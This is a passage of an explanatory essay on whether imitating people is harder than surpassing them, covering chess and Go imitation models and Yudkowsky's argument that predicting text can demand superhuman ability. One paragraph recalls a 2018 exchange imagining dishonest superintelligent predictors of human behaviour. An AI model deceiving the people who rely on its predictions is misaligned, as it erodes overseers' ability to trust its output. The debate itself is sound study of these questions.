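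Satisfying a scholar is easier than matching Shusaku's distribution, because the scholar has only the same games to go by and cannot detect an imitation from habits that left no trace in them. John Fairbairn, a historian of Go, argued in the same forum discussion that a player's style is largely a matter of consistently pursuing his preferred kind of game from start to finish. He wrote that researchers in Asia who had used AI to study the old masters regarded Shusaku as highly consistent, willing to start slowly in order to be sure of reaching his goal. But Fairbairn admitted that he had never been able to detect a style in Dosaku, a great master of the seventeenth century, so he would have little besides playing strength by which to judge an imitation of him.

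Fairbairn added that some of this research was meant to help historians detect forged games, a serious problem with old Chinese records. He had seen no explanation of how it measured style, however. A forger has an easier job than Yudkowsky's program, since he can take his time writing both sides of a game and needs only to convince readers. A fair test of the program would also be difficult to arrange, because a scholar of Shusaku would recognise the surviving games from memory and would have to be given genuine ones he had never seen.

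Imitating Shusaku is therefore hard much more because of a shortage of data than a shortage of ability. Making a program stronger would not reveal his preferences, but even a network he could beat would learn a good deal about them from another 45,000 of his games. Ability still matters, because an imitator has to read ahead as well as he did, which programs can now do. A better learner could also learn more from the same 890 games by using what it knows about his teacher, his opponents and the openings of his time.

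In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky treated the supply of human examples as a separate difficulty. He imagined superintelligent predictors of human behaviour, some of them dishonest, and estimated that exposing the dishonest ones could take 14 million samples of real human behaviour, perhaps for each dishonest predictor. Christiano guessed that the number per dishonest predictor could be a constant, given some tricky mathematics. Both were thinking of living people, who can provide more samples.

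## Chess: programs trained to reproduce ordinary players' mistakes

Living chess players provide far more game records than any Go master of the past. People play over a million games a day on Lichess, a free website that publishes the records with the players' strength and, for recent games, the time left on their clocks. Since 2020, researchers have used these records to build programs that play like a person of a chosen strength, including the mistakes.

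Machines had surpassed people long before that. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in 1997, and by 2005 no human could compete with the best programs. Superiority came about fifteen years before imitation, although for most of that time programmers were only trying to win.

### Ratings and the first Maia networks

A chess rating is a single number that goes up when a player wins and down when the player loses. Beating a much stronger opponent raises it more than beating a weak one. Most rating systems descend from the one devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated d points above the opponent should score on average

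1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. The Lichess average in 2020 was 1525, and one player in ten was above 2000.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tried to predict the move that a player of a given rating would make. They first tested the usual way of weakening a chess program, which is to limit how far ahead it looks. They limited Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, to fifteen different depths and compared its moves with those in human games. Stronger versions better predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including players they would beat every time, so limiting the depth made Stockfish easier to beat without making it err where people do.

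The researchers then used the network design of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, but they trained it on human games. In each position the network gives every legal move a probability, and training raises the probability of the move the person played. They trained nine networks, called Maia, each on games from a single 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. Maia plays from the network's probabilities without looking ahead.

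Each Maia network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near the rating band it was trained on. Stockfish at every depth predicted strong players better than weak ones, and Leela predicted all levels about equally well. The Maia networks had therefore learned something about how people at a particular level play, including the mistakes they make, and not only about good chess.

### From 51.6% to 57.1%

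Researchers have measured the move-matching accuracy of several later models on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. Blitz games give each player between three and eight minutes. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and everything after either player's clock first falls below 30 seconds.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Accuracy |
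|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie | 2024 | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Allie with look-ahead | 2024 | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

Maia-2 replaced the nine Maia networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie, introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts the next move in a game much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. It can also look ahead, for longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer, but this added only 0.2 points. GPT-3.5, a general language model, did better than both early Maia models, probably in part because it could read the earlier moves of the game.

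Maia-3 comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*. They found that giving the model the previous seven positions as well as the current one improved it substantially, but going back 31 positions brought no further gain. They also changed the network's design. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adjusts how strongly the squares influence one another based on the position, so distant squares on the same diagonal can be closely linked.

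The same design also strengthened Leela, a superhuman program. Monroe and colleagues trained a separate network with 191 million parameters on games Leela had played against itself. Using this network raised Leela's playing strength by over 100 Elo points. By comparison, fourteen months of work on Stockfish had gained about 46 points in a similar test. With networks of this design, Leela later won three computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

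Monroe and colleagues concluded that strength and likeness to humans need not be opposing goals. This is true of network design, because a better way of representing the board helps with either goal, but the trained networks are not interchangeable. In a comparison on a set of blitz games in *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), what a network learned from made more difference than how strong it was. The top choice of a strong Leela network matched 41% of the moves people had played, compared with 50% for Maia and 56% for Allie.

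### How much of the rest is chance

Maia-3 fails to predict 43% of the moves in the test. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) states that the ceiling on prediction accuracy for amateur players is far below 100%, but gives no figure. Measuring the ceiling directly would require putting a player in the same position many times with no memory of the earlier attempts, and game records contain almost no repeated positions after the opening.

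Allie predicted some kinds of moves more accurately than others. It correctly predicted 87% of players' pawn promotions and 74% of their castling moves, and its accuracy rose as games went on.

In Siu and Istead's tests, Allie's top choice matched about 56% of players' moves, and Allie gave the move actually played an average probability of about 44%. A perfect model of the player with three moves would produce similar figures, 60% and 46%. If Allie's probabilities were exactly the players' own, 56% would be the noise ceiling for these games, and a player returned to the same position would repeat the move 44% of the time.

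A program that lacks relevant information, such as the time left on the clock, can produce the same pair of numbers. The only way to tell whether a program lacks information or the players' moves are partly random is to supply more information and see whether its accuracy rises.

In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical models and gave only one of them each player's remaining time and the speed of the last few moves. That model matched 56.2% of players' moves, and the other matched 55.5%. The gap grew to 2.4 percentage points when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left. A larger version with the clock data matched 57.9% of moves in new games from May 2026, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3, under the conditions of Maia-3's own test.

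*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reported much bigger gains in accuracy in slower games, 5.2 points from the last 20 moves and another 2.4 from the clock. But the final accuracy was 55.2%, so the model scored only about 48% without either input. Maia-2, which uses neither, usually does better than that, so these gains probably overstate what the extra information would add to a good model.

Making the model larger helps less and less. Maia-3 scored 55.4% with 5 million parameters, 56.6% with 23 million and 57.1% with 79 million. Larger networks and clock data together seem unlikely to raise the score on ordinary players by more than a few points. The rest of the 43% that the largest model misses probably comes from chance or from things that game records don't contain, such as which line the player had been calculating or whether something had distracted them.

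### Whether matching moves is the right test

As the example of the player with three moves shows, a model can score well on move-matching accuracy and still imitate a player poorly. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) argued that the measure penalises natural human variation. They adapted Maia-2 to sixteen leading players, including Fischer, Kasparov and Tal, but this raised its average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. When they added a short search through possible continuations, accuracy fell to 26.3%.

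They also compared the distributions of the players' and the models' moves. They compressed the boards before and after each move into a single point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid, and counted the moves in each cell. They measured the distance between a player's distribution and the model's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. By this measure, the search made the model more like the players, reducing the average divergence from 0.141 to 0.101.

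This is weak evidence that the searching model plays more like Fischer. The map pools moves from all positions, so a model could fill the cells in the right proportions while choosing the wrong move in most positions. The researchers noted that some of the improvement may come from the search spreading the moves more evenly. Two samples of one player's own games differed by only 0.046 on average, while the two most similar champions differed by 0.101, about as much as the best model differed from the player it imitated.

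Yang and colleagues defended move-matching accuracy in *StudentSim*, which includes a test on individual chess players, arguing that a game record contains only one move per position and so gives no distribution to compare with a model's. That is true of any single position, but a researcher can still test a model's probabilities across many positions, because the average penalty in bits needs only the move the player made in each one and still rewards a model for getting the distribution right. Many chess researchers now report this penalty, or something equivalent, alongside accuracy.

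Another test is whether a model blunders as often as people do in the same positions. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from their models' probabilities and used Stockfish to judge the moves. In positions where the players were nearly out of time, the players blundered on 11.6% of moves, compared with 11.4% for the model that could see the clock and 9.5% for the one that couldn't. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first model the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its blunder rate dropped to 9.0%.

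The model without clock information played too weakly when players had plenty of time and too well when they were short of it, because it had learned an average of the two. Its accuracy alone would hardly have revealed this, but a judge who looked at the last minute of several games might notice it.

A judge might also notice the speed of play. People who were nearly out of time took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The model given the remaining time predicted 1.3 seconds and the model without it predicted 3.1, so a program that paced itself by the 3.1-second prediction would be noticeably slow in a time scramble. When Allie played people on Lichess, some complained that it took too long in positions with only one sensible move. Dziwniel and Lu did not test whether people could tell their model from a human.

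### Recognising and copying one player

The models described so far imitate a typical player of a given rating. Imitating a particular person is harder, but programs can already recognise one. Tang and colleagues trained a network on the games of 1,100 Lichess players, 100 from each of eleven levels. Given about 20 new games by one of these players, it identified the player correctly 89% of the time, compared with a 1 in 1,100 chance for a random guess. It needed so few new games because it had already trained on a long record of each player's games.

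Copying an individual player requires many of that player's games. In earlier work, researchers adapted Maia to individual players by continuing its training on their games. The adapted model imitated a player better than the original only when it had at least 5,000 of the player's games, and with 1,000 it was often worse. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours.

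Tang and colleagues reduced the number of games needed to about 20. They first trained Maia-2 on players with long records, giving each player a list of numbers that adjusts the model's predictions to that person. For a new player, they used the recognition network to find the most similar of these players, blended their lists, and adjusted the result to fit the new player's games. The method, called Maia4All, raised accuracy on new players from 51.5% to 53.2% with 20 games, and to 53.7% with 500.

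The improvement from 20 games is modest. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, puts the gain from the older method at four to five points for players with enough games. Twenty games appear to be enough to identify a player's type, but distinguishing them from others of that type appears to take thousands. If the same holds in Go, which it may not, Shusaku's 890 games would place him among similar masters without fully distinguishing him from them.

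Carlson's model also learned a short list of numbers representing each player's style, which improved its predictions after about two games. The benefit was about five times as large for players rated 1000 to 1250 as for those rated 2250 to 2500. He suggested that a wider range of moves seems reasonable to weaker players. The benefit vanished when strong players had less than ten seconds left, which suggests that they play much alike under such time pressure.

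### Imitating a grandmaster's calculation

Maia-3 does not look ahead, and its output, like that of KataGo's human network, is closer to a player's first impression of a position. Strong players also calculate, so the containment argument implies that Maia-3 should predict their moves poorly. Carlson tested this with a program called Matilda, which has Stockfish evaluate the sixteen moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities. A small additional network then revises Maia-3's probabilities based on the evaluations.

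For blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut the average penalty by 18.5%. To measure how much Stockfish's scores contributed, Carlson trained two versions on the same data, one with the scores and one without. The scores reduced the penalty by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The version without them was barely better than Maia-3.

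The largest gains came in positions where Maia-3's most likely move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it by choosing Stockfish's preferred move. When players chose a move other than Stockfish's, the scores made the predictions slightly worse. Grandmasters who calculate accurately would produce this pattern, but so would players who secretly used a computer. Cheating is a serious concern at this level. Accounts that Lichess had labelled as programs or flagged for breaking its rules made up 76% to 98% of the raw records above 3000. Carlson removed all of these accounts, but any cheaters Lichess had not caught would remain.

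A test in Go makes cheating a less likely explanation. Carlson combined KataGo's human network with KataGo's search in the same way. The search reduced the penalty by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, when no program could have helped a professional, and by 2.2% for professional games from 2025. It made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

Carlson had hardly any Stockfish evaluations for chess players rated below 2800, so his chess results cannot show whether calculation helps in imitating ordinary players. The results for Go amateurs and Allie's gain of 0.2 points suggest that it helps very little. An imitator seems to need to calculate about as much as the person it imitates. This supports a modest form of the containment argument, in which the imitator has to match the original's abilities, but not the idea that it has to exceed them.

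### A stronger player from weak players' games

An AI can also surpass people as a side effect of imitating them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained three models to predict the next move in games by weak players, rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less likely moves. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it predicted, and near 0 it always plays the most likely one. At low temperatures, the first two models became stronger than any player whose games they had learned from, but the third did not.

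The model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the player whose three moves have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Rescaling turns these into 78%, 20% and 2%.

Favouring likely moves makes a model stronger if people's mistakes are scattered across different moves, as it did for KataGo's human network. Suppose that a game depends on ten positions, and that in each one a weak player finds the right move 70% of the time and otherwise makes one of several errors. The player will get all ten right in fewer than 3% of games. A model that has learned these probabilities and always plays the likeliest move will get all ten right every time, which none of the players it learned from could do.

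The effect disappears when people share a mistake. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the model at low temperature will fall into it every time. In Brown and VanLehn's terms for arithmetic errors, averaging removes slips but not bugs. This limits how far a model can outplay the players it imitates by averaging, since it can never find a move that almost none of them would play.

The result is consistent with the claim that exact imitation is harder than surpassing, because lowering the temperature strengthens the model while making it a worse copy of the players' distribution. It does reverse the usual order, since these models first learned to imitate and the researchers then obtained a superior player by lowering the temperature. The model without a clock in Dziwniel and Lu's study was too strong for a different reason. It chose its moves at a temperature of 1, but its predictions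 averaged over situations that its input did not distinguish.

### What a model retains when it plays badly

A model that imitates a beginner might lack a stronger player's knowledge, or have it and not use it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in Maia-2, which uses the same network for every skill level and takes the player's rating as an input. The researchers could therefore give it the same position at eleven ratings, from below 1100 to above 2000, and see what changed inside the network.

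They gathered over a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating, switched to the best move at some higher rating and played it at every rating above that. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move.

They also drew up a list of 172 chess concepts, each a yes-or-no fact about the board that a simple rule can determine, such as whether an opponent is threatening a particular piece. Other concepts cover control of squares, king and queen safety, and tactical patterns. In 94% of the positions, at least one concept marked a problem that the model's low-rated move ignored and its high-rated move dealt with.

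To find out whether the model registered these facts, the researchers used probes, which are simple formulas that try to read a fact from the numbers inside a network. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating and tested it on new positions. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. When Maia-2 imitated a beginner who overlooks a threat, its network still recorded the threat.

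The researchers then tested whether better moves could be recovered from the same internal state. They froze the whole network except the output layer, which turns the final internal numbers into move probabilities and contains 8% of the parameters. For each of the 71 concepts with enough examples, they retrained a separate copy of this layer to choose the best move. Averaged over the 71 copies, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8% at ratings below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% at the highest ratings tested.

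Two further experiments support the finding. In the first, the researchers trained output layers only on the network's internal states at the highest rating. These layers still reached 80.0% when applied to the lowest ratings, so the information must take much the same form at both. In the second, the researchers strengthened the internal signals associated with the relevant concept, without retraining anything. This raised accuracy at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random signals. They concluded that a change of rating mainly alters how Maia-2 uses the information it has encoded, although they did not claim that nothing else changes.

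The 82.8% figure comes from positions that the researchers chose because the model got them wrong at the lowest rating and right at higher ones, so the starting score was low by design. For that figure, they also tested each retrained layer on positions involving the concept it specialised in. On positions involving other concepts, these layers did worse than the original at all but the lowest ratings. The test was like giving a beginner puzzles from a chapter headed "save the threatened knight", whereas a player in a real game has to work out which idea applies.

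The concepts are also fairly elementary. They describe the current position, and Jiao and colleagues left plans that take several moves for future work. A player rated 1100 knows what a threatened knight is and often saves it, so a model has to detect the threat to predict how often such a player will save the knight. It is therefore unsurprising that Maia-2 detects threats at every rating, and any good imitator of weak players would probably do the same.

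The experiment with retrained output layers shows that a model can imitate weak players while retaining what it learned from strong ones. It does not show whether imitating a weak player requires a strong player's knowledge, because Maia-2 was trained on games at every level and had to predict good players and beginners with the same network. Nothing in that training would have rewarded it for discarding what it had learned about better moves when the rating is low. Jiao and colleagues similarly argued that when a simulated student makes errors like a novice's, this does not show that the model's knowledge matches the novice's.

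The first Maia networks offer a better test, because each learned from a single band of ratings, and the one for 1100 saw no expert games. If knowledge of strong play were important for imitating weak players, these networks should be clearly worse than Maia-2 at imitating them. Tang and colleagues compared them on individual players rated up to 1600, and the Maia networks' top choices matched 50.0% of the moves, while Maia-2's matched 50.1%. Maia-2's probabilities were better, with an average penalty of about 2.3 bits per move compared with 2.6 for the Maia networks. But Maia-2 also has a newer design, so the difference may not come from having seen stronger players.

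Repeating the experiments of Jiao and colleagues on the Maia network trained on players rated around 1100 would answer the question more directly. If its internal state also yielded the best moves after a change to the output layer, that knowledge would have to come from weak players' games alone. The results in *Transcendence* suggest that the network would have some of this knowledge, since weak players as a group find many good moves that any one of them often misses. An imitator trained on their games would therefore know more than a typical member of the group.

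## Text: predicting the next word that a person wrote

Developers train language models on people's writing much as researchers trained the Maia networks on people's games. They split each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token the writer used. A chess network trained like this ends up with more chess knowledge than a typical player in its data. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Yudkowsky argued that language models could go much further, because predicting people can take more intelligence than people have.

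He was answering the common argument that a model trained to imitate human writing cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. He replied that the training rewards prediction, and that a text can be much harder to predict than to write. He also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Most readers accepted the first point, but several disputed the second.

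### Texts that are easier to write than to predict

Some texts are hard to predict because the writer worked in a different order from the reader. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and a good one is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The person making the list starts with the text, computes its hash and writes the hash first. A predictor reading from left to right sees the hash first. To predict the text, it would have to reverse the hash.

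Recovering a text from its hash is infeasible only if there are too many possible texts to try. On 29 November 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title, according to thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Presumably they hashed likely titles until one matched. Someone who knew more about Anthropic's research would have needed fewer guesses, but such knowledge would not have helped if Hoskinson had hashed a long string of random characters.

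Other texts report what happened in the world. Researchers can write up experimental results that they could not have predicted, and journalists can report news that they could not have predicted. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives the example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of doctors writing case notes on patients with a new disease that they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes that down. To predict the word "fever", a model has to know something about the disease.

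Suppose one in ten coughing patients farms bats, and 90% of the bat farmers develop a fever, compared with 20% of the other patients. A model that hasn't learned this difference gives "fever" a probability of 27% for everyone, and gets a penalty of 1.9 bits whenever a bat farmer develops one. A model that has learned it gives bat farmers a probability of 90%, and its penalty in those cases is 0.15 bits. Training therefore favours the second model, even if none of the doctors noticed the pattern. The model would need enough notes to find the pattern, just as an imitator of Shusaku needs enough games.

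Yudkowsky suggested that perhaps no human would be smart enough to predict some events in the news. AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports that one company founder's program turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Founders whose programs failed are less likely to talk about them, but Alexander believed the several founders he had met.

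Yudkowsky also pointed out that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, one for each layer of its network. A person may spend an hour writing a rap battle, and training rewards a model for predicting each token of it within those steps.

In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, Ranard (2026) designed a test in which a model reads a technical paper up to a certain point and writes a forecast of what comes next. In the main version, it forecasts the rest of an equation. A separate model then assigns a probability to the real continuation, once with the forecast and once without it. If the probability is higher with the forecast, the forecast contained information about the hidden text. Almost any relevant text might raise the probability a little, so Ranard compared the forecasts with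 controls that used a recent passage from the paper instead.

Yudkowsky's simplest example was a person making up words: "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagined a mind that heard the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the person had posted on social media, and gave "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss would be only 2.3 bits on a word that nobody had ever used in that way before, while the speaker only had to say the word. Such a mind would be far cleverer than the speaker, and it could play the speaker very well, as the actress in the same post plays someone else's mistakes.

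The example makes a persuasive case that prediction is difficult, but it assumes that the person's posts contain enough information to make the word predictable. If the choice of "mongo" depended on a chance event in the speaker's brain, a 20% probability would be too high however intelligent the predictor was, because the noise ceiling applies to superhuman minds as well as to chess programs.

### A list of primes

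Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, such as 3233, 53, 61. The writer picks 53 and 61 and multiplies them. A predictor that has read only 3233 has to factor it to know that 53 comes next, which takes sixteen attempts if it tries each prime in order. It can then get 61 with one division. If the writer had put the primes first, the predictor would also have needed only one multiplication.

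Suppose the writer picks two different two-digit primes at random and writes the smaller one first. There are 21 two-digit primes, which make 210 pairs, so each line has an entropy of log₂ 210 ≈ 7.7 bits. An ideal predictor's loss is therefore 7.7 bits per line, whether the primes or their product come first. If the product comes first, all of that loss is on the product and none is on the primes. A predictor that can't factor, and treats the 21 primes as equally likely, loses another 4.4 bits on the first prime. The order therefore affects how much computation ideal prediction takes, even though the entropy is the same.

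With numbers this small, a predictor could memorise all 210 products. No table could hold the products of primes with hundreds of digits, and if a predictor couldn't factor them, its loss would be about a thousand bits higher per line. Yudkowsky accepted that GPT models would obviously fail at this.

Factoring records rose quickly in 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit (260-digit) number. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the work would have taken a single graphics processor about 4,900 days, and Lu put its cost at about $414,000. That month, Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with help from the company's Claude model. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that this took ten days and up to 2,048 graphics processors.

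Both used versions of the number field sieve, a decades-old method. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size that protects much of the internet, would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring Weis's, by the usual formula for the method's running time. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported in December that rumours of an AI factoring such a number had not proved true.

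Factoring numbers of that size is therefore infeasible by any published method. That may change, since Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind encryption, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. Those problems may or may not include factoring. Yudkowsky's example also works with much smaller numbers, because a language model in training has to compute its probabilities in a single pass through its network and can't run for ten days in a data centre.

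The same difficulty arises when a model writes such a list itself. The human writer chose the primes first and remembered them while writing the product. A language model's internal state depends only on the text so far, and chance enters only when the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. If the software draws the digits of 3233 one at a time, the model has no earlier choice of primes to look up, so it has to factor the number it has just written. The model could choose the primes in advance by a fixed rule, but then it would always write the same line in the same context. Many current models can write private notes before they answer, so they can choose the primes and multiply them there before starting the line.

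### Producing samples and stating probabilities

A short program can imitate the writer of the list exactly by picking two primes at random, multiplying them and printing the result. Its lines have the same distribution as the writer's, so no judge could tell them apart. But it can't predict the writer's next prime from the product, because it can't factor.

Yudkowsky made this distinction by comparing GPTs with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The first network succeeds if its samples look typical. A next-token predictor has to give a high probability to the exact text a person wrote, which is often much harder.

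In a 1994 paper on learning distributions, Michael Kearns and colleagues distinguished a generator, which produces samples from a distribution, from an evaluator, which calculates the probability of any given output. They showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some distributions have a small and fast generator but no small and fast evaluator.

Yudkowsky's list is not quite an example of their result, because the probability of a complete line is easy to calculate. It is 1/210 if both factors are two-digit primes and the product is right. The hard part is giving the probabilities in order, with the product first. The list becomes an example if the writer leaves out the primes. Then 3233 has a probability of 1/210, while 3211 has a probability of 0 because it is 13 × 13 × 19. For large numbers, nobody knows how to tell these two kinds apart without factoring them.

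| Task | Work needed when the primes are large |
|---|---|
| Write a typical line | Find two primes and multiply them |
| Check a finished line | Test two numbers for being prime and multiply them |
| Predict the product after the primes | One multiplication |
| Predict the primes after the product | Factoring |
| State the probability of a product on its own | Factoring, as far as anyone knows |

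Finding and testing primes is quick even when they have hundreds of digits, so only the last two tasks are hard.

The examples therefore show that predicting people can be harder than acting like them. This differs from the claim Yudkowsky made in 2018, because exact imitation only requires acting like people. The two tasks are the same for a model that writes by sampling each token from its own predictions, without private notes, because its writing has the right distribution only if its predictions are right.

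### What a low loss guarantees

Developers measure a model's predictions by its loss, which is the average penalty per token. It is the same penalty as in the example of the player with three moves. If p is the probability that people write a certain token in a certain context, and q is the probability that the model gives it, then

average of log₂(1/q) = average of log₂(1/p) + average of log₂(p/q),

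where each average is over what people write. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, and the second is the KL divergence of the model from the people. Training can reduce only the second term. If it reached zero, the model would match the people's distribution exactly. Nobody knows how far any model is from that point, for the same reason that nobody knows the noise ceiling in chess.

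A model's loss can be very close to the minimum even if the model is a poor imitator. Suppose that a model copies people perfectly except that, 5% of the time, it writes a token that no person would write there. Its loss is only log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits above the minimum, because the loss is averaged over what people write, and the model gives those tokens only slightly too little probability. But the model has a 99.4% chance of writing at least one token that no person would write in a passage of 100 tokens, and a judge would probably notice. If we averaged over what the model writes instead, the KL divergence would be infinite, as it was for the robot that stacked blocks slowly.

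A commenter on Yudkowsky's post relayed an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that such slips also compound. During training, a model sees only text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text, and it treats its own mistakes as if a person had made them. The commenter had seen ChatGPT say that a queen still on the board had been captured, then continue as if the queen were gone. Another commenter replied that people also make mistakes mid-thought, but notice and fix them.

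dxu and habryka, in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between two forum users, discussed why people are better at this. habryka argued that people get feedback on long chains of thought, so they learn to avoid whatever throws them off. A language model that goes wrong at some point in a task will go wrong there every time.

The strongest version of LeCun's argument, that long outputs must end in nonsense, has turned out to be wrong. In July 2026 AGI Friday judged that someone who cared only about productivity would get more done with a week's access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 than with a full-time junior software developer. To do that work, a model has to build on its own earlier output for long stretches. But models like Fable 5 were also trained on their own outputs, so their success does not show that training on prediction alone would have been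 enough.

### Kulveit's objection

Kulveit agreed with Yudkowsky that learning to predict text does not stop at human intelligence. But he thought Yudkowsky made a type error in comparing the difficulty of "the GPT task" with that of "being a human", because a task has no definite difficulty until someone says how well it has to be done.

Kulveit pointed out that human brains also learn by constantly predicting their sensory input. Predicting the signals from a retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, because either would require understanding practically everything. Predicting them well enough to live a normal life is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but that comparison holds the human to a much lower standard than the machine. By the standards that people and GPT-4 actually met, neither task is harder, since people would fail to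 predict text as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4 would fail at what people do. Kulveit added that such failures are little evidence of which is smarter. A phone, for example, isn't smarter than a person just because it can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't.

He also argued that a hard task does not make its solver smart. He asked readers to prove P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in computer science, in the next five minutes for a prize of a million dollars. They would fail and be no smarter for having tried. In his view, brains and language models are limited by their design and resources, and neither comes close to the limits of its task.

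One reader replied that they had predicted their sensory input rather well during those five minutes because they were sitting in a quiet room. The reader accepted that the two tasks might be equally hard in the limit but thought the analogy failed for the predictions that brains and GPTs actually have to make. The reply is somewhat convincing, because a person can go through most days without meeting anything as hard to predict as the results section of a physics paper, whereas a model is trained on such texts all the time.

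Yudkowsky answered that he wrote his post to rebut the argument that imitating human text can't make an AI smarter than the people who wrote it. He had not meant to claim that the training task would still be harder if both tasks were done perfectly, and he wrote of that claim, "I agree this is just false". Kulveit agreed that the argument about imitation was wrong but still thought that the post gave bad reasons for rejecting it.

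Another reader suggested that "harder than being a human" should mean that the task is harder to do perfectly than to do as well as humans do it, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. The same reader noted that the claim is then true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of π, because people do almost nothing perfectly. The claim is still a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI can't surpass human ability. But it doesn't distinguish imitation from other tasks, since training on almost any score would keep rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

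LessWrong users later reassessed the post in the forum's annual review. One reviewer wrote that it reached a correct conclusion by an invalid argument. Another complained that the title described what GPTs are, while the argument concerned only the task developers train them on. A third defended Yudkowsky, saying he had described only the direction in which training pushes a model that is already about as able as a human. On that reading, his examples are good, because a model that learned to factor, forecast or diagnose better than people would have a lower loss.

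Kulveit thought that GPT-4 was superhuman in breadth, since it models the writing of all humanity. He compared it to Amazon's recommendation system, which recommends products to a hundred million customers better than a person could. A person who studied one customer closely would probably do better for that customer. He guessed that if every human studied one other human in depth, humanity would predict text significantly better than GPT-4. Programs that imitate individual chess players have a similar weakness, because with only a few of a player's games they can identify the player's type but not much more.

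habryka expected that a model trained on human text would develop many vastly superhuman abilities before its output matched people's writing. His examples were remembering facts, predicting the next token and writing code quickly. On the last two, the order of events in text is the same as in chess: machines became better than any human at a measurable skill while they were still imperfect imitators. None of the three skills requires a better understanding of people than people have.

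### Simulators

Yudkowsky ended his post by writing that GPTs are not simulators either. He was probably thinking of *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who compared a trained model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how any situation will develop, but they are not one of the objects in it. Similarly, a model can continue a text by any author or about any character, adding one token at a time. The characters are products of this process, and a model can produce a foolish character without being foolish itself. *Playing Dumb* found something similar in chess, where Maia-2 still detected the threats that its imitation of a beginner ignored.

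Yudkowsky and janus agree that the ability of the best writer in a body of text doesn't limit what a model can learn from it. janus wrote that something able to predict everything would be more formidable than any of the people it predicts. In janus's view, the most a model can learn depends on what all the texts together reveal about the world.

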